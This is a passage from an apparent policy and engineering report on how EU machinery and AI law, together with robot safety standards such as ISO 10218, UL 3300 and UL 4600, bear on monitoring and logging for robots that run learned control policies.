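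The construction equipment makers' association CECE and three other industry groups asked in a joint paper for a delay to the Machinery Regulation's own provisions on AI and cybersecurity (CECE, 2025). The European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC) opposed postponing the assessment of AI machinery by notified bodies, arguing that a delay would create more uncertainty and probably lead to machinery that broke the rules. Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 did not postpone the Machinery Regulation's existing AI provisions.

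The unions also object to the transfer. In *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe’s Workers*, Ståhl and Romani (2026) make the ETUC's case with the example of a forklift whose AI braking system fails to recognise a person. The driver brakes in time, but there is no record to show whether the sensors, the training data or the AI system was at fault. Ståhl and Romani argue that the change leaves workers without AI-specific safeguards until replacement rules are ready. They also argue that harmonised standards cannot fill the gap, because a standard can explain how to meet a legal duty but cannot create one.

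They are right about standards, but the transfer is not the main cause of the delay. The same regulation postponed the AI Act's rules for high-risk AI in all products from August 2027 to August 2028, so workers would have waited just as long without the transfer. The AI Act's transitional rule also favours manufacturers by letting a provider that has sold one unit of a model keep selling that model without meeting the new requirements, as long as the design stays the same. Machinery law may be stricter on this point, unless the Commission copies the rule.

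The transfer did change what happens if the Commission is late. The AI Act's duties would have begun on a fixed date without further legislation, but the machinery duties begin only when a delegated act applies. If the Commission missed its deadline, Article 10(4) would stay in place for longer.

The overlap argument is also weak for monitoring. Assessing one machine twice is a burden, but Article 10(4) requires so little that Article 72 would have duplicated almost nothing. As Ståhl and Romani point out, the AI Act already had provisions for combining its procedures with those of other product laws. For example, according to the European Commission's summary of Article 72, providers that already have a monitoring system under such a law can add the AI Act's requirements to it.

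The Commission did not study the effects of the move in advance. Its November 2025 proposal did not include the change to machinery law, and it carried out no separate impact assessment for the proposal, according to the Department for the Economy. For now, the move has limited practical importance, because the British government expects relatively few machines to count as high-risk. If so, manufacturers of most robots with learned policies will have no duty like the one in Article 72 under either arrangement.

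### A monitoring plan for two robots

A manufacturer can write a plan without waiting for the Commission's template. A plan like the one below would go beyond the wording of Article 10(4) for version A and would prepare the manufacturer for 2028 for version B. The numbers are examples, since neither law sets any.

The robots themselves can supply operating hours, software versions, failed tasks and stops by the safety functions, with a short recording of the moments around each stop. Customers report injuries and near misses, and technicians note what they see on visits. As the recordings will often show employees, data protection law applies to them. The sales contract should settle at least these points:

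- which data the robot sends automatically, and how long the customer keeps the rest (six months would match the minimum in Article 26)
- how soon the customer reports an event, for example within 24 hours for an injury and a week for a near miss
- notice of changes at the site, such as a moved camera or new lighting
- access for test visits, and to the robot and its logs after an accident
- a ban on using the recordings to evaluate employees
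- a duty to pass the same terms on to anyone who leases or buys the robot

A large customer may refuse some of these terms, and a second-hand buyer may never see them. If version B's detector comes from a supplier, the robot's manufacturer also has to pass the data from the customer on to that supplier, which requires a second contract.

| Robot | Indicator | Source | Threshold for action | Owner |
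| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A and B | Injuries | Customer reports | One | Head of product safety |
| A and B | Dangerous failures without injury | Customer reports, recordings | Five a month in the fleet, or two at one site | Head of product safety |
| A and B | Protective stops per 1,000 hours | Safety controller | Up by a quarter in a month | Head of field service |
| A and B | Failed tasks, by site and software version | Robot logs | Double the site's usual rate | Lead policy engineer |
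| B | People the detector missed | Contact sensors, test walks, recordings | One | Lead detector engineer |
| B | Stops with nobody nearby | Recordings | Up by half in a month | Lead detector engineer |

A real plan would name a person and a deputy for each job title. *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, an article from the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, warns deployers that an organisational chart does not prove human oversight. It asks for evidence such as a named reviewer, the authority to decide, a trigger for intervention and a route for escalating problems. A manufacturer's plan needs the same details, or an alert may sit in a shared inbox while everyone assumes someone else is dealing with it.

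A threshold of five dangerous failures a month keeps false alarms rare. If such failures happen once in 100,000 hours, the fleet will average 1.7 a month. Assuming the failures are independent, chance alone will produce five or more in a month about once every three years. But if an update doubled the failure rate, the fleet would have only about a one in four chance of reaching the threshold in any given month, so the manufacturer would take about four months on average to notice. With a threshold of four, it would notice in a little over two months, but would have a false alarm about once a year.

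Frequent events reveal a change much sooner. If the safety functions stop a robot once every 1,000 hours, the fleet will have about 167 stops a month, and chance alone would seldom raise that number by a quarter. Such a rise might still have a harmless cause, such as extra staff walking around a warehouse before Christmas, so someone has to look at the recordings to find out.

Version B's performance is harder to measure because a detector does not record the people it misses. The manufacturer needs evidence from elsewhere, such as a contact sensor that registers a touch when the detector had reported nobody nearby. It can also send employees on test walks in front of the robots. Five walks a month at each of fifty sites make 3,000 a year. If the detector missed nobody, the manufacturer could say with 95% confidence that the detector misses the person on fewer than about one in 1,000 such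 walks. That is weak evidence for a function that people rely on every shift, and the walks will include a worker crouching behind a pallet only if somebody thinks to test that.

### What authorities collect

Authorities gather their own data under Article 6 of the Machinery Regulation, mainly to decide which machines belong on the Annex I list. The Commission weighs the probability and severity of harm, taking account of how many people a hazard could affect, how often they are exposed and whether the harm is reversible. It must consider known accidents, "close calls", defects found through market surveillance, and at least four years of data on accidents and damage to health.

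Member states supply this information every five years. The first deadline was 20 July 2025, so the next is in July 2030, three and a half years after the regulation begins to apply. They must report on every category in Annex I, but on any other category only if they are already concerned about its absence from the list. A government that has heard of no problems with learned policies therefore need not report on them. If a member state becomes concerned about a category at any time, it must inform the Commission, which must then assess that category immediately.

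The European Commission's current study of accident data shows how hard such an assessment can be. The Commission's minutes of an April 2026 meeting list inconsistent national data, limited detail and different reporting methods among the study's difficulties. Participants asked for the root cause of each accident, in particular whether the machine was at fault. CECE's summary of the same meeting, *Machinery Expert Group (MEG)* (2026), reports that the available EU data are limited in how well they separate faults in design or conformity assessment from misuse and unforeseeable behaviour.

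Learned policies will make that separation harder. An accident report may record that a robot arm struck a worker, but not which version of the policy was running or that a cleaner had moved a camera the night before. Data on close calls will probably be even scarcer. The Machinery Regulation does not require employers to report them, and a manufacturer has to inform the authorities only if it has reason to believe that the robot breaks the rules and presents a risk.

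## What ISO 10218, UL 3300 and related standards ask for

Article 10(4) of the Machinery Regulation leaves the details of monitoring to the manufacturer. Technical standards often supply such details, but the main robot standards cover robot design, testing and instructions. Although they can limit the harm a learned policy does, they give manufacturers little help in finding out how the policy behaves at customers' sites.

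### Industrial robots

The main safety standard for industrial robots is ISO 10218. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) revised both parts in February 2025, for the first time since 2011. ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements — Part 1* is for the robot's manufacturer and treats the robot as an incomplete machine. Part 2, ISO's *Robotics* (2025), is for the integrator, the company that combines the robot with grippers, workpieces and guards into a working installation. A start-up that sells a robot ready for work, including its control policy, would need both parts. The American version is ANSI/A3 R15.06-2025.

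ISO cannot oblige anyone to follow its standards. In the EU, manufacturers follow them mainly for the presumption of conformity, and customers may also write them into purchase contracts. (US law gives standards a different kind of weight.)

ISO 10218 applies only in workplaces that keep the public out, such as factories, laboratories and warehouses. Neither part of the standard covers the hazards of mobility when a robot arm is mounted on a mobile platform. The standard therefore covers the arms of version A, the two-armed warehouse robot with conventional protection, but not its driving. ISO is drafting a separate standard for industrial mobile robots.

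Part 2 covers operation, maintenance and disposal only as matters that the integrator must design for and explain in the instructions. The main chapters of Part 1 cover risk assessment, design, verification and information for use. The instruction handbook has headings for maintenance, changed components and emergencies. No heading concerns field data, event logs, incident analysis or software updates, so the standard appears to require manufacturers to give users information but not to collect any from them. ISO revised the standard in light of experience since 2011, but that took fourteen years, and a manufacturer needs to learn of faults in its policy, such as dropping cups, much sooner.

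Machine learning does not appear in Part 1's headings either, and some of the standard's concepts fit it poorly. ISO defines a robot application as a machine that includes the robot, its workpieces and a "task program". It no longer uses the term "collaborative robot", because whether people can safely work beside a robot depends on the task, and only a particular application can be validated as collaborative. This approach suits an arm that repeats one task all day, but with a vision-language-action model, a worker can create a new task by saying a sentence, and nobody will have validated it. The integrator could restrict the robot to tested instructions, but that would limit the flexibility that is much of the reason for buying it.

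### What a performance level measures

ISO 10218 relies on other standards, including ISO 13849, for the reliability of safety functions. ISO 13849 defines five performance levels, each tied to a range for the average probability of a dangerous failure per hour. A dangerous failure is one that could leave the function unable to protect someone.

| Performance level | Dangerous failures per hour | Average time between failures |
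| --- | --- | --- |
| a | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | 10,000 to 100,000 hours |
| b | 3 × 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | 100,000 to 330,000 hours |
| c | 10⁻⁶ to 3 × 10⁻⁶ | 330,000 to 1 million hours |
| d | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ | 1 to 10 million hours |
| e | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ | 10 to 100 million hours |

The 2011 edition of ISO 10218 made performance level d the normal requirement for a robot's safety functions. At that level, a safety function on a robot that runs 4,000 hours a year would fail dangerously at most once every 250 years on average. A fleet of 500 such robots could therefore average up to two of these failures a year. The 2025 edition divides robots into two classes with different functional safety requirements and adds a test of the maximum force a Class I robot can exert. According to Control Design's *ISO 10218 update makes functional-safety requirements more explicit*, the revision spells out requirements that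 the old edition only implied.

Engineers establish level d by calculation rather than by running a robot for a million hours. The calculation takes into account the failure rates of components such as relays and sensors, any duplicate channels, and the share of faults that self-tests will catch. Engineers must also guard against a single cause disabling both channels, and follow a disciplined process for writing the software.

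This works for a laser scanner, but not for the learned detector in version B. The network can miss a worker crouching behind a pallet while every component works as designed, so the failure rates of the camera and processor do not predict how often this will happen. A second channel adds little if it runs the same network on similar images, because both copies are likely to miss the same worker. A manufacturer could correctly calculate level d for the detector's hardware even if the network missed one person in a thousand.

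### Limiting a policy without inspecting it

The conventional approach works better for version A because the safety functions do not need to predict what the policy will do. ISO lists two safety functions that matter most when people share a space with the robot: speed and separation monitoring, and power and force limiting.

Speed and separation monitoring keeps enough distance between the robot and a person for the robot to stop before they touch. The usual calculation comes from ISO/TS 15066, a 2016 specification that ISO has now merged into ISO 10218. In simplified form, the minimum distance is

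*S* = *v*ₕ(*t*ᵣ + *t*ₛ) + *v*ᵣ*t*ᵣ + *b* + *c*

Here *v*ₕ is the person's speed, *v*ᵣ the robot's speed towards the person, *t*ᵣ the time the system takes to react, *t*ₛ the time the robot then takes to stop, and *b* its braking distance. The last term, *c*, allows for measurement errors and for a hand reaching past the point where the sensor detects the body.

Suppose a person walks at 1.6 metres per second, the usual assumption, towards an arm moving at 1 metre per second. The system reacts in 0.1 seconds and the arm stops in another 0.3. The person covers 0.64 metres in that time, and the arm covers 0.10 metres before braking and about 0.15 while braking. The robot must therefore begin to stop when the distance to the person is 0.89 metres plus the allowance *c*.

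The formula does not include the learned policy, so the manufacturer needs only a reliable limit on the arm's speed, a reliable measurement of the distance to the person, and a known stopping time. Part 1 of ISO 10218 includes a method for measuring stopping times and stopping distances.

Power and force limiting permits contact but keeps it gentle enough to avoid injury. The robot moves slowly, and its safety controller stops it if joint sensors detect too much force. ISO/TS 15066 gave limits for different parts of the body, such as 140 newtons for a hand trapped against a surface. The policy can still move the arm into someone's hand, but the safety controller should stop the arm before it crushes the hand.

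When the manufacturer installs a new policy, the speed limit and the scanner stay the same and keep working. Their performance levels remain valid as long as the update does not alter either function. This makes conventional protection attractive to a company that retrains its policy every month.

### Harm within the limits

The policy can still make the calculation wrong by changing the physical conditions on which the calculation is based. An arm takes longer to stop with a heavy load. If the robot picked up a crate that doubled the stopping time to 0.6 seconds, the distance in the example would grow from 0.89 to about 1.5 metres. ISO 10218 has a section on payload settings, but a setting is useful only if it matches the load, and a learned policy may choose which objects to pick up. The manufacturer can assume the heaviest load the gripper can hold, which makes the robot slower, or add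 a safety function that stops the arm when the load is too heavy.

Force limits depend on what touches the person. A push that is harmless from a padded forearm can drive a screwdriver into a hand. An integrator who knows the robot will handle only cardboard boxes can rule out this kind of injury, but a robot that uses a learned policy to tidy a workbench will eventually pick up something sharp.

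Neither function helps with the kettle of boiling water. The robot could tip it over even at a safe distance from a person, who could then walk through the spill. Both parts of ISO 10218 exclude hazards from handling loads "the nature of which" can lead to dangerous situations, and give molten metals, acids and radiating materials as examples. Boiling water is not among the examples, but the exclusion arguably covers it. If so, a manufacturer whose robot carries kettles gets no presumption of conformity for the risk of scalding and has to find its own way to control that risk.

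The simplest approach is to keep the hazard away from the policy, for example with a sealed container or a rule that the robot never carries hot liquids. Software that enforces such a rule has to recognise a hot kettle, which probably requires another neural network.

### Robots that fall when they stop

Conventional protection also relies on the robot being safe once it stops. When someone presses the emergency stop on a fixed arm, the motors lose power and brakes hold the arm, but a two-legged robot falls over when it loses power. If its mass is 60 kilograms and its centre of mass drops 0.8 metres, the fall releases about 470 joules, as much as a five-kilogram dumbbell dropped from nearly ten metres.

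The draft of ISO 25785-1, *Robotics — Safety requirements for dynamically stable industrial mobile robots*, covers legged and wheeled robots that need active control to keep their balance and "could become unstable in the absence of power". Like ISO 10218, it applies only to workplaces that exclude or restrict the public. A second part, on integration, will follow.

A designer has a few options, none as simple as cutting the power. The robot can kneel or sit before its motors switch off, which takes time. It can stand still under power, but the stop then depends on the balance controller. Or the operator can keep people out of the area where the robot might land, but then they can't work side by side with it. *A Pathway Study For Future Humanoid Standards* (Prather, 2025), written for the engineering association IEEE, has a long chapter on stability. According to The Robot Report, the study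 group wants measurable criteria for stability, test methods, and standards for how a robot responds to a fall.

If the balance controller is a learned policy, as it is on many legged robots, the policy and the safety layer are no longer separate. Keeping the robot upright during an emergency stop is arguably a safety function. If so, on the broad reading of "self-evolving", a manufacturer selling such a robot in the EU would need a notified body to assess the controller. The manufacturer would also need to show that the controller is reliable, and calculating the failure rates of its components would not be enough.

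ISO 25785-1 was still unpublished in September 2026 and had no announced publication date, according to Le Fil Robotique's *Robots humanoïdes* (2026), which summarises a guide from Robot Magazine. *How Global Safety Standards for Humanoid Robotics Are Being Built*, an article by Novanta, a component supplier that takes part in the work, dates the start of its development to July 2025. By June 2026 the text had reached the committee draft stage, when the committee comments on it and major changes are still possible. DIN, the German standards body, lists a planned European version. Manufacturers that sell walking robots to European factories in January 2027 will probably have to justify their fall protection without a dedicated standard.

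### Robots among the public

Robots in hotels, shops and airports fall outside ISO 10218, and a standard for them must allow for untrained people. UL's *Service, Communication, Information, Education and Entertainment Robots* (2024), or UL 3300, is an American and Canadian standard for these robots. Its scope includes commercial service robots that can operate without a trained person intervening. It covers the safety of the robotic function and supplements the standards for the product's other functions, so a robot that also dispenses drinks would have to meet the requirements for drinks dispensers too.

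UL Standards & Engagement, which publishes UL 3300, describes the standard in *How Standards are Making Robots Safe for Public and Commercial Spaces*. A manufacturer must build the robot so that it causes no danger in normal use or foreseeable misuse, with safeguards that address how it moves, how it handles objects and what kinds of people use it. These are design requirements. Neither the description nor the standard's published scope points to a duty to collect field data, keep logs or investigate incidents, or to special rules for learned controllers.

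"Foreseeable misuse" is a broad category in a hotel lobby, where children may hang from the robot's arm or cover its camera. A manufacturer can test for both, but it will learn what else guests do mostly from robots already in use. A certificate based on the design gives the manufacturer no particular reason to monitor those robots.

ISO 13482, which dates from 2014, is the international standard for personal care robots. Unlike most machinery standards, it allows close interaction and some physical contact between people and the robot. Guidance from ISO (2019) extends its use to all service robots. Le Fil Robotique reported that a new edition was in the final stage of approval in September 2026 but not yet published. A care home that buys a robot in early 2027 may therefore receive one designed to a standard written before vision-language-action models existed.

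### Standing under the Machinery Regulation

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Decision (EU) 2026/2015* (2026) added the 2025 editions of both parts of ISO 10218 to the list of harmonised standards for the Machinery Directive on 7 September 2026. The same decision repeals that list on 20 January 2027, when the Machinery Regulation replaces the directive, so the presumption of conformity through this list will last about four and a half months.

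IBF Solutions reports that the Commission expects to publish the first list of standards under the regulation before the end of 2026, and that it should include the vast majority of the standards on the old list. If ISO 10218 is among them, the new list may cite it with one of the planned restrictions for AI safety. The manufacturer of version A could then rely on the standard for its emergency stop and speed limits, but would need its own evidence for any requirements on self-evolving behaviour.

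The European Commission has asked for standards that would close this gap. Its *Annexes to the Commission Implementing Decision on a standardisation request* (2025) call for robotics standards with provisions for safety functions that rely on machine learning. The request also covers standards for machinery with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour" that operates with some autonomy, even if machine learning performs no safety function, which could include version A's policy.

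The European standards bodies had until 20 January 2026 to adopt the most urgent standards and have until 2034 for the rest. ISO 10218-2 could hardly have met the request, because the European standards committee approved it on 3 January 2025, 17 days before the date of the request. Its annex on EU law refers only to the old directive. In April 2026, the European Commission recorded concerns that existing standards only partly covered the new AI and cybersecurity requirements.

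Even an unrestricted citation would not give a presumption of conformity with the manufacturer's monitoring duty under Article 10(4), because the presumption covers only the essential health and safety requirements. A company can therefore follow every clause of ISO 10218 and still break the law by ignoring complaints. This could change once the Commission adds AI requirements to the regulation's annex. If they include monitoring, a harmonised standard could specify how to meet that requirement.

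### A standard that does ask for field data

UL 4600, first published in 2020, covers autonomous products that operate without human supervision and was written mainly for self-driving vehicles. It requires the manufacturer to write a safety case, a structured argument that the product is acceptably safe, with evidence for each claim. The standard lists many topics that the argument must address, including machine learning, but mostly leaves the choice of technical solution to the manufacturer.

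The manufacturer must then check the argument against experience with safety performance indicators. Each indicator is a measurement with a threshold, tied to one claim in the safety case. If the measurement crosses the threshold, the claim is false or the evidence for it is inadequate. The manufacturer then has to correct the product or the argument, even if nobody has been hurt.

Suppose the safety case for a kitchen robot claims that it never carries an open container of hot liquid within a metre of a person. Before the sale, the evidence might be a few thousand test runs. After the sale, the indicator could be how many times per thousand trips with hot liquid the robot came within a metre of a person, and the manufacturer might set the threshold at one. Two close approaches in a thousand trips would show that the robot was not behaving as claimed, perhaps months before it scalded anyone.

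The same method can test the assumptions behind conventional protection. The distance calculation for version A assumed that people walk at 1.6 metres per second. In a warehouse where staff run to meet a delivery deadline, that assumption may be wrong several times a shift, and the robot's scanner could measure how often. A performance level does not reflect these errors, because the scanner and brakes are working correctly.

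Under UL 4600, the manufacturer chooses the claims and the thresholds, so it can set a threshold that its robot will never reach. The standard requires an independent assessment, which makes this harder but does not produce an agreed number. Following UL 4600 also gives no presumption of conformity in the EU, because only standards from the European standards bodies can become harmonised standards. Few robot makers have a commercial reason to adopt a vehicle standard voluntarily. The standard's indicators also require recorded data, so the manufacturer has nothing to count unless the kitchen robot stores its distance from people on each trip with the kettle.

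## Recording what the robot did and why

From 20 January 2027, Annex III of the EU Machinery Regulation will require new machines to record changes to their software. Some machines with machine-learned behaviour must also record how their safety systems reach decisions. Neither duty clearly covers the inputs a learned policy received or the actions it took. A manufacturer that wants to know how often its kitchen robot carried a kettle too close to someone will have to record more than the law requires.

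### Changes to the software

Section 1.1.9 of Annex III to the Machinery Regulation covers "corruption", meaning accidental or deliberate tampering that could make a machine unsafe. A machine must be able to show at any time which software it needs to operate safely. It must also collect evidence when someone intervenes in its software or changes the software or its configuration, with or without permission. The same applies to some hardware, such as a service port that gives access to safety-critical software.

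Section 1.2.1(f) adds a "tracing log" of interventions and of any safety software versions uploaded after the sale. The log must stay enabled for five years after each upload. This rule applies to every control system, whether or not it uses machine learning.

CENELEC's *Safety of machinery* (2026), a draft of the European standard EN 50742, turns these clauses into specific requirements. Each record must identify the type of intervention and show the order of events, for example with a timestamp or a running counter. The machine must also record the deletion of a log file. Where digital logging is not reasonably practicable, a seal that breaks when someone opens a cover is enough.

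The draft covers less than the law appears to. Section 1.1.9 refers to the software installed on the machine, without limiting this to safety software. The draft requires a change to be logged only if it affects safety settings, safety software, the display of safety instructions, or operator-interface settings that can create hazards. In version A, the warehouse robot with conventional protection, the learned policy normally falls into none of these categories. Its manufacturer could replace the policy every month, comply with the draft, and have no record of which version was running when the arm struck someone. Logging the policy's version number as well would take a few bytes per update.

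The draft also excludes ordinary safety stops, such as those triggered when a person breaks a light curtain, although they are among the most useful events to count in a monitoring plan. The log doesn't have to contain the software itself, since a version number or checksum is enough to identify an update. A manufacturer that may later need to rerun an old policy therefore has to archive it separately. A policy with seven billion weights at two bytes each takes up 14 GB, so ten years of monthly versions would fit in 1.7 TB.

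### Decisions by safety systems

A second list in section 1.2.1 applies only to machines that have self-evolving behaviour and can operate with some autonomy. Point (b) requires these machines to record data on the "safety related decision-making process" of their software-based safety systems and to keep the data for one year after collecting it.

This covers version B's learned detector of people if "self-evolving" is read broadly, but it does not cover a frozen detector if the term is read narrowly.

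The result for version A is odd. On the broad reading, its learned policy makes the whole machine self-evolving, but point (b) requires data only about software that ensures a safety function. The robot would have to record that its scanner measured a person at 0.8 metres and that the safety controller stopped the arm, but not why the policy was swinging the arm towards that person. If the policy makes the robot pour boiling water over someone's hand while every safety function works correctly, point (b) may require no data about the accident.

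Ståhl and Romani give the example of a forklift with an AI braking system that fails to recognise a person. They want a record that the driver or a safety representative could use to find the cause. On the broad reading of point (b), a forklift sold after January 2027 would have to keep data on the failed decision. This would partly answer their complaint, but the regulation provides for disclosure only to a national authority.

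### Event logs under the AI Act

Article 12 of the AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be technically able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help to identify risks and substantial modifications, support the provider's post-market monitoring, and let the deployer monitor the system in operation. Article 19 requires the provider to keep any logs it controls for a period appropriate to the system's purpose, and for at least six months.

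Article 12 sets minimum log contents only for certain biometric systems, which must log details such as the start and end of each use. For a robot, the provider decides which events are relevant. A detector that logged every stop but no images might satisfy the article, although nobody could use its logs to find the people it had missed.

Both articles will apply to machinery only through the delegated acts that Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 requires by August 2028. *Navigating the Machinery Regulation*, a commentary on smart robots, had pointed out that the two laws overlap on data recording. The Commission will have to combine both sets of rules in one annex.

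| Rule | Trigger | Content | Retention | Permitted use |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Machinery Regulation, 1.1.9 | An intervention in software or certain hardware, or a change to software or configuration | Evidence of the intervention or change | No period stated | No limit stated |
| Machinery Regulation, 1.2.1(f) | An intervention, or an upload of safety software after sale | Data about the intervention, and the software version | Five years after upload | "Exclusively" to show conformity to an authority that asks |
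| Machinery Regulation, 1.2.1, second list, (b) | A decision by a software-based safety system in a self-evolving machine | Data on the decision-making process | One year after collection | "Exclusively" to show conformity to an authority that asks |
| AI Act, Articles 12 and 19 (in machinery law by August 2028) | An event relevant to risk, modification or monitoring | No minimum for robots | At least six months | Includes post-market monitoring |

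### What "exclusively" rules out

Under the Machinery Regulation, the tracing log and the decision data exist "exclusively to demonstrate the conformity" of the machine when a competent national authority makes a reasoned request. Taken literally, this would prevent a manufacturer from using its detector's decision data to check whether the detector works.

A more plausible interpretation is that the word limits what the law requires. The manufacturer must keep the data for authorities, and this clause does not require it to give the data to anyone else, but it may still learn from the data. Annex III sets requirements for the design and construction of machines, so it would be a strange place to ban a company from using its own data. The same regulation requires manufacturers to investigate complaints and correct unsafe machines, which is harder if they have to ignore the best evidence.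 CENELEC's draft also fits this interpretation, because it requires readable logs and instructions for accessing them, and recommends documenting binary formats so that anyone can write a converter.

The literal reading still has some force, because legislators could have left out the word "exclusively". They may have wanted to protect manufacturers' trade secrets or to stop employers from using safety logs to watch staff. No court can have ruled on the clause yet, because it does not apply until January 2027.

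A cautious manufacturer can avoid the dispute by keeping two logs of the same events, one for authorities and one for monitoring. The monitoring log has its own retention period and its own basis in the sales contract. For software versions and safety stops, the extra storage is negligible.

Injured people can also obtain evidence through the courts. The EU's new product liability directive, which covers products sold after 9 December 2026, lets a court order a manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence once the claimant has made a plausible case. It makes no exception for machine logs. If the manufacturer fails to disclose the evidence, the court must presume that the product was defective, unless the manufacturer rebuts that presumption.

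### What a neural network's decision leaves to record

A conventional safety controller's decision is easy to record. For example, a log might show that the scanner detected a person at 0.8 metres, the limit was 0.9 metres, and the controller stopped the arm. Anyone can check those numbers against the rule. A neural network has no such rule, so the closest available check is to rerun the same calculation.

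For a learned policy, the calculation that produced a chunk of actions *A* can be written as

*A* = *f*(*w*, *o*, *h*, *z*)

Here *w* is the set of weights, *o* the observation (images, instruction and joint positions), *h* anything the software carried over from earlier moments, and *z* the random numbers it drew. An investigator who has all four and the same software can recompute *A* and compare it with the logged chunk. If the two differ clearly, part of the record is missing or wrong. Tiny differences are normal, because graphics processors may add numbers in a different order each time, which changes the rounding.

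The observation takes up the most space. Ordinary video compression discards detail, so a replay from compressed video gives the network slightly different images from those it originally received and may produce a different action. But many policies shrink each image to 224 by 224 pixels before using it, and three such images take up only about 450 kB uncompressed. At three decisions a second, the exact input takes up 4.9 GB an hour, less than twice as much as the compressed video in the storage example below.

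The following sizes assume a two-armed robot with three cameras, fourteen joints and a seven-billion-weight policy that makes three decisions a second.

| Record | Size per hour | Use |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Model version | A few bytes | Essential for replay |
| Random numbers and output actions | About 20 MB | The numbers are needed for replay, the actions to check it |
| Exact input images | 4.9 GB | Essential for replay |
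| Compressed video | 2.7 GB | Description, and approximate replay |
| Internal activations | About 2.3 TB | Detailed description |
| Monitor scores | Under 1 MB | Description |
| Safety-function triggers | Under 1 MB | Description |

Internal activations are the intermediate numbers a network computes between its input and its output. They take up an enormous amount of storage, and an investigator with a complete replay can regenerate them. They are also very hard to interpret without the input images. If a runtime monitor uses activations to predict failures, the manufacturer might keep a small summary of them.

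A replay shows what the network computed, and an investigator can test why by changing one input at a time. If editing a yellow box out of the image stops the arm from swinging towards the worker, the box probably contributed to the movement. This works well for a single decision but less well for a whole accident, because a different first movement would have changed every later camera image. The investigator needs a simulation to work out what would have happened after that first movement.

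Monitor scores need more caution because a score is a machine's assessment. *Robot testimony*, a chapter on criminal evidence, discusses driving assistants that interpret erratic steering or drooping eyelids as signs of fatigue. It argues that courts need to vet such assessments before relying on them. A log entry giving a 92% chance of failure likewise records the monitor's estimate, but does not show whether the estimate was correct or what caused any failure.

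Point (b) does not specify which of these records a manufacturer must keep. The cheapest option for version B would be to keep the detector's version and its output for each image. An authority could then see that the detector detected nobody at 10:42, but not whether somebody was there. The detector also makes a decision each time it does not stop the robot, so a strict authority could ask for images from the whole year.

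### How much video to keep

Suppose version B has three cameras and records each at 2 Mbit/s, for a total of 6 Mbit/s, or 2.7 GB an hour. Over 4,000 hours, one robot would record 10.8 TB and the fleet of 500 would record 5.4 PB. At an assumed price of $20 per terabyte per month, storing a full year of video would cost about $2,600 a year per robot, or $1.3 million for the fleet. That is affordable for an expensive robot. But nobody could watch two million hours of video, and software can only find the kinds of failure it was designed to detect.

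The usual alternative is to save video only around alarms. The robot keeps recent video in a temporary buffer and, after an alarm, saves perhaps the 45 seconds before it and the 15 seconds after. Each 60-second clip from three cameras takes up 45 MB. With one alarm every ten hours, a robot would save 18 GB a year and the fleet 9 TB, one six-hundredth of the amount saved by continuous recording.

These clips omit failures that no alarm caught. If dangerous failures happen once every 100,000 hours, the fleet has twenty a year. A monitor that catches 80% of them would give the manufacturer sixteen clips and no sign of the other four failures. The manufacturer could not calculate the 80% from the clips alone, because that also requires a count of the missed failures. If a software update made the monitor worse, the number of clips might fall, and the robot would appear to have become safer.

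Random clips help only with common problems. If each robot also saved one random minute every ten hours, the fleet would collect about 3,300 hours of video a year. That is enough to estimate how often the robots drop boxes, but a failure that happens once in 100,000 hours would appear in the sample about once in thirty years.

A longer buffer is more useful for rare failures because it gives people time to report them before the robot overwrites the video. Version B works about 77 hours a week and produces 208 GB of video in that time, which a cheap drive can hold. If the sales contract gives customers a week to report a near miss, the video will still exist when the report arrives. A button on the robot would let a worker save the last few minutes without filling in a form. Contact sensors can also trigger the robot to save a clip, even when the detector registered nobody nearby.

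The robot can continuously record nearly everything except images. Position, speed and torque for fourteen joints, stored a hundred times a second, take up about 60 MB an hour, or 240 GB a year. A sensible design for version B would keep this data and the detector's outputs for a year, images for a week, and clips of alarms, contacts and reported events for longer. It is uncertain whether this would satisfy point (b), because most of the images the detector used to make its decisions would be deleted after a week.

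### Clocks and tampering

A robot's cameras, its safety controller and the computer that runs the policy may have separate clocks. If a person walks towards an arm at 1.6 metres per second while the arm approaches at 1 metre per second, the distance between them shrinks by 26 centimetres in a tenth of a second. If the clocks differ by a tenth of a second, it could be impossible to tell whether the stop command came before or after the contact.

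CENELEC's draft accepts relative time and even counts of how often the machine has started. These are enough to show the order of software updates, but not to compare a robot's log with the warehouse's security cameras. The Precision Time Protocol, a common industrial standard, can synchronise devices on a local network to well under a millisecond. The log should give separate times for taking the image, computing the action and starting the movement, because a policy that runs on a remote computer may act on an old image.

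The draft requires protection against tampering and allows deletion only through an authorised procedure. One common method is a hash chain. A hash function *H* turns any file into a short code that changes completely if anyone alters the file. For each record *r*ᵢ, the robot computes

*h*ᵢ = *H*(*r*ᵢ, *h*ᵢ₋₁)

so each code depends on every earlier record. Someone who edits Tuesday's entry would have to recompute every code after it.

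A manufacturer that controls the whole log could rewrite earlier entries unnoticed, and it has a motive to do so if the log shows that its robot was at fault. To prevent this, the robot can send the latest hash in the log's chain to the customer or another outside party every day. The manufacturer could still fail to record something. If the chain contains only the hash of each video, the manufacturer can delete the video when its retention period ends without breaking the chain.

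### The people in the recordings

Video from a warehouse robot shows people at work, so the EU's General Data Protection Regulation applies. Data protection and privacy law remains in force alongside the AI Act under the amended Article 2(7), reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). A manufacturer needs a legal basis for the recordings, a stated purpose, and a reason for each retention period. The possibility that footage might be useful later does not justify keeping a year of continuous video. In Germany, the works council also has a say in whether an employer introduces equipment that can monitor employees' behaviour.

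Blurring faces reduces the intrusion but can spoil the evidence. If a detector missed a worker whose face was half hidden by a hood, a blurred image will not reproduce the error. The manufacturer could blur the clips that engineers see every day, keep encrypted originals only for injuries and serious near misses, and require two people to approve opening them.

The same problem is worse for home robots, because they may film children, guests and medical equipment. Data protection law exempts purely household activities, but the exemption covers the householder, not a company that collects the video. If version C, the home robot, counts as a household appliance, the Machinery Regulation's logging rules do not apply to it, so its manufacturer cannot cite them as a reason for recording. The manufacturer could more easily justify storing the buffer on the robot and uploading a clip only when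 the householder agrees, but it would then probably learn little about failures that householders find embarrassing or don't notice.

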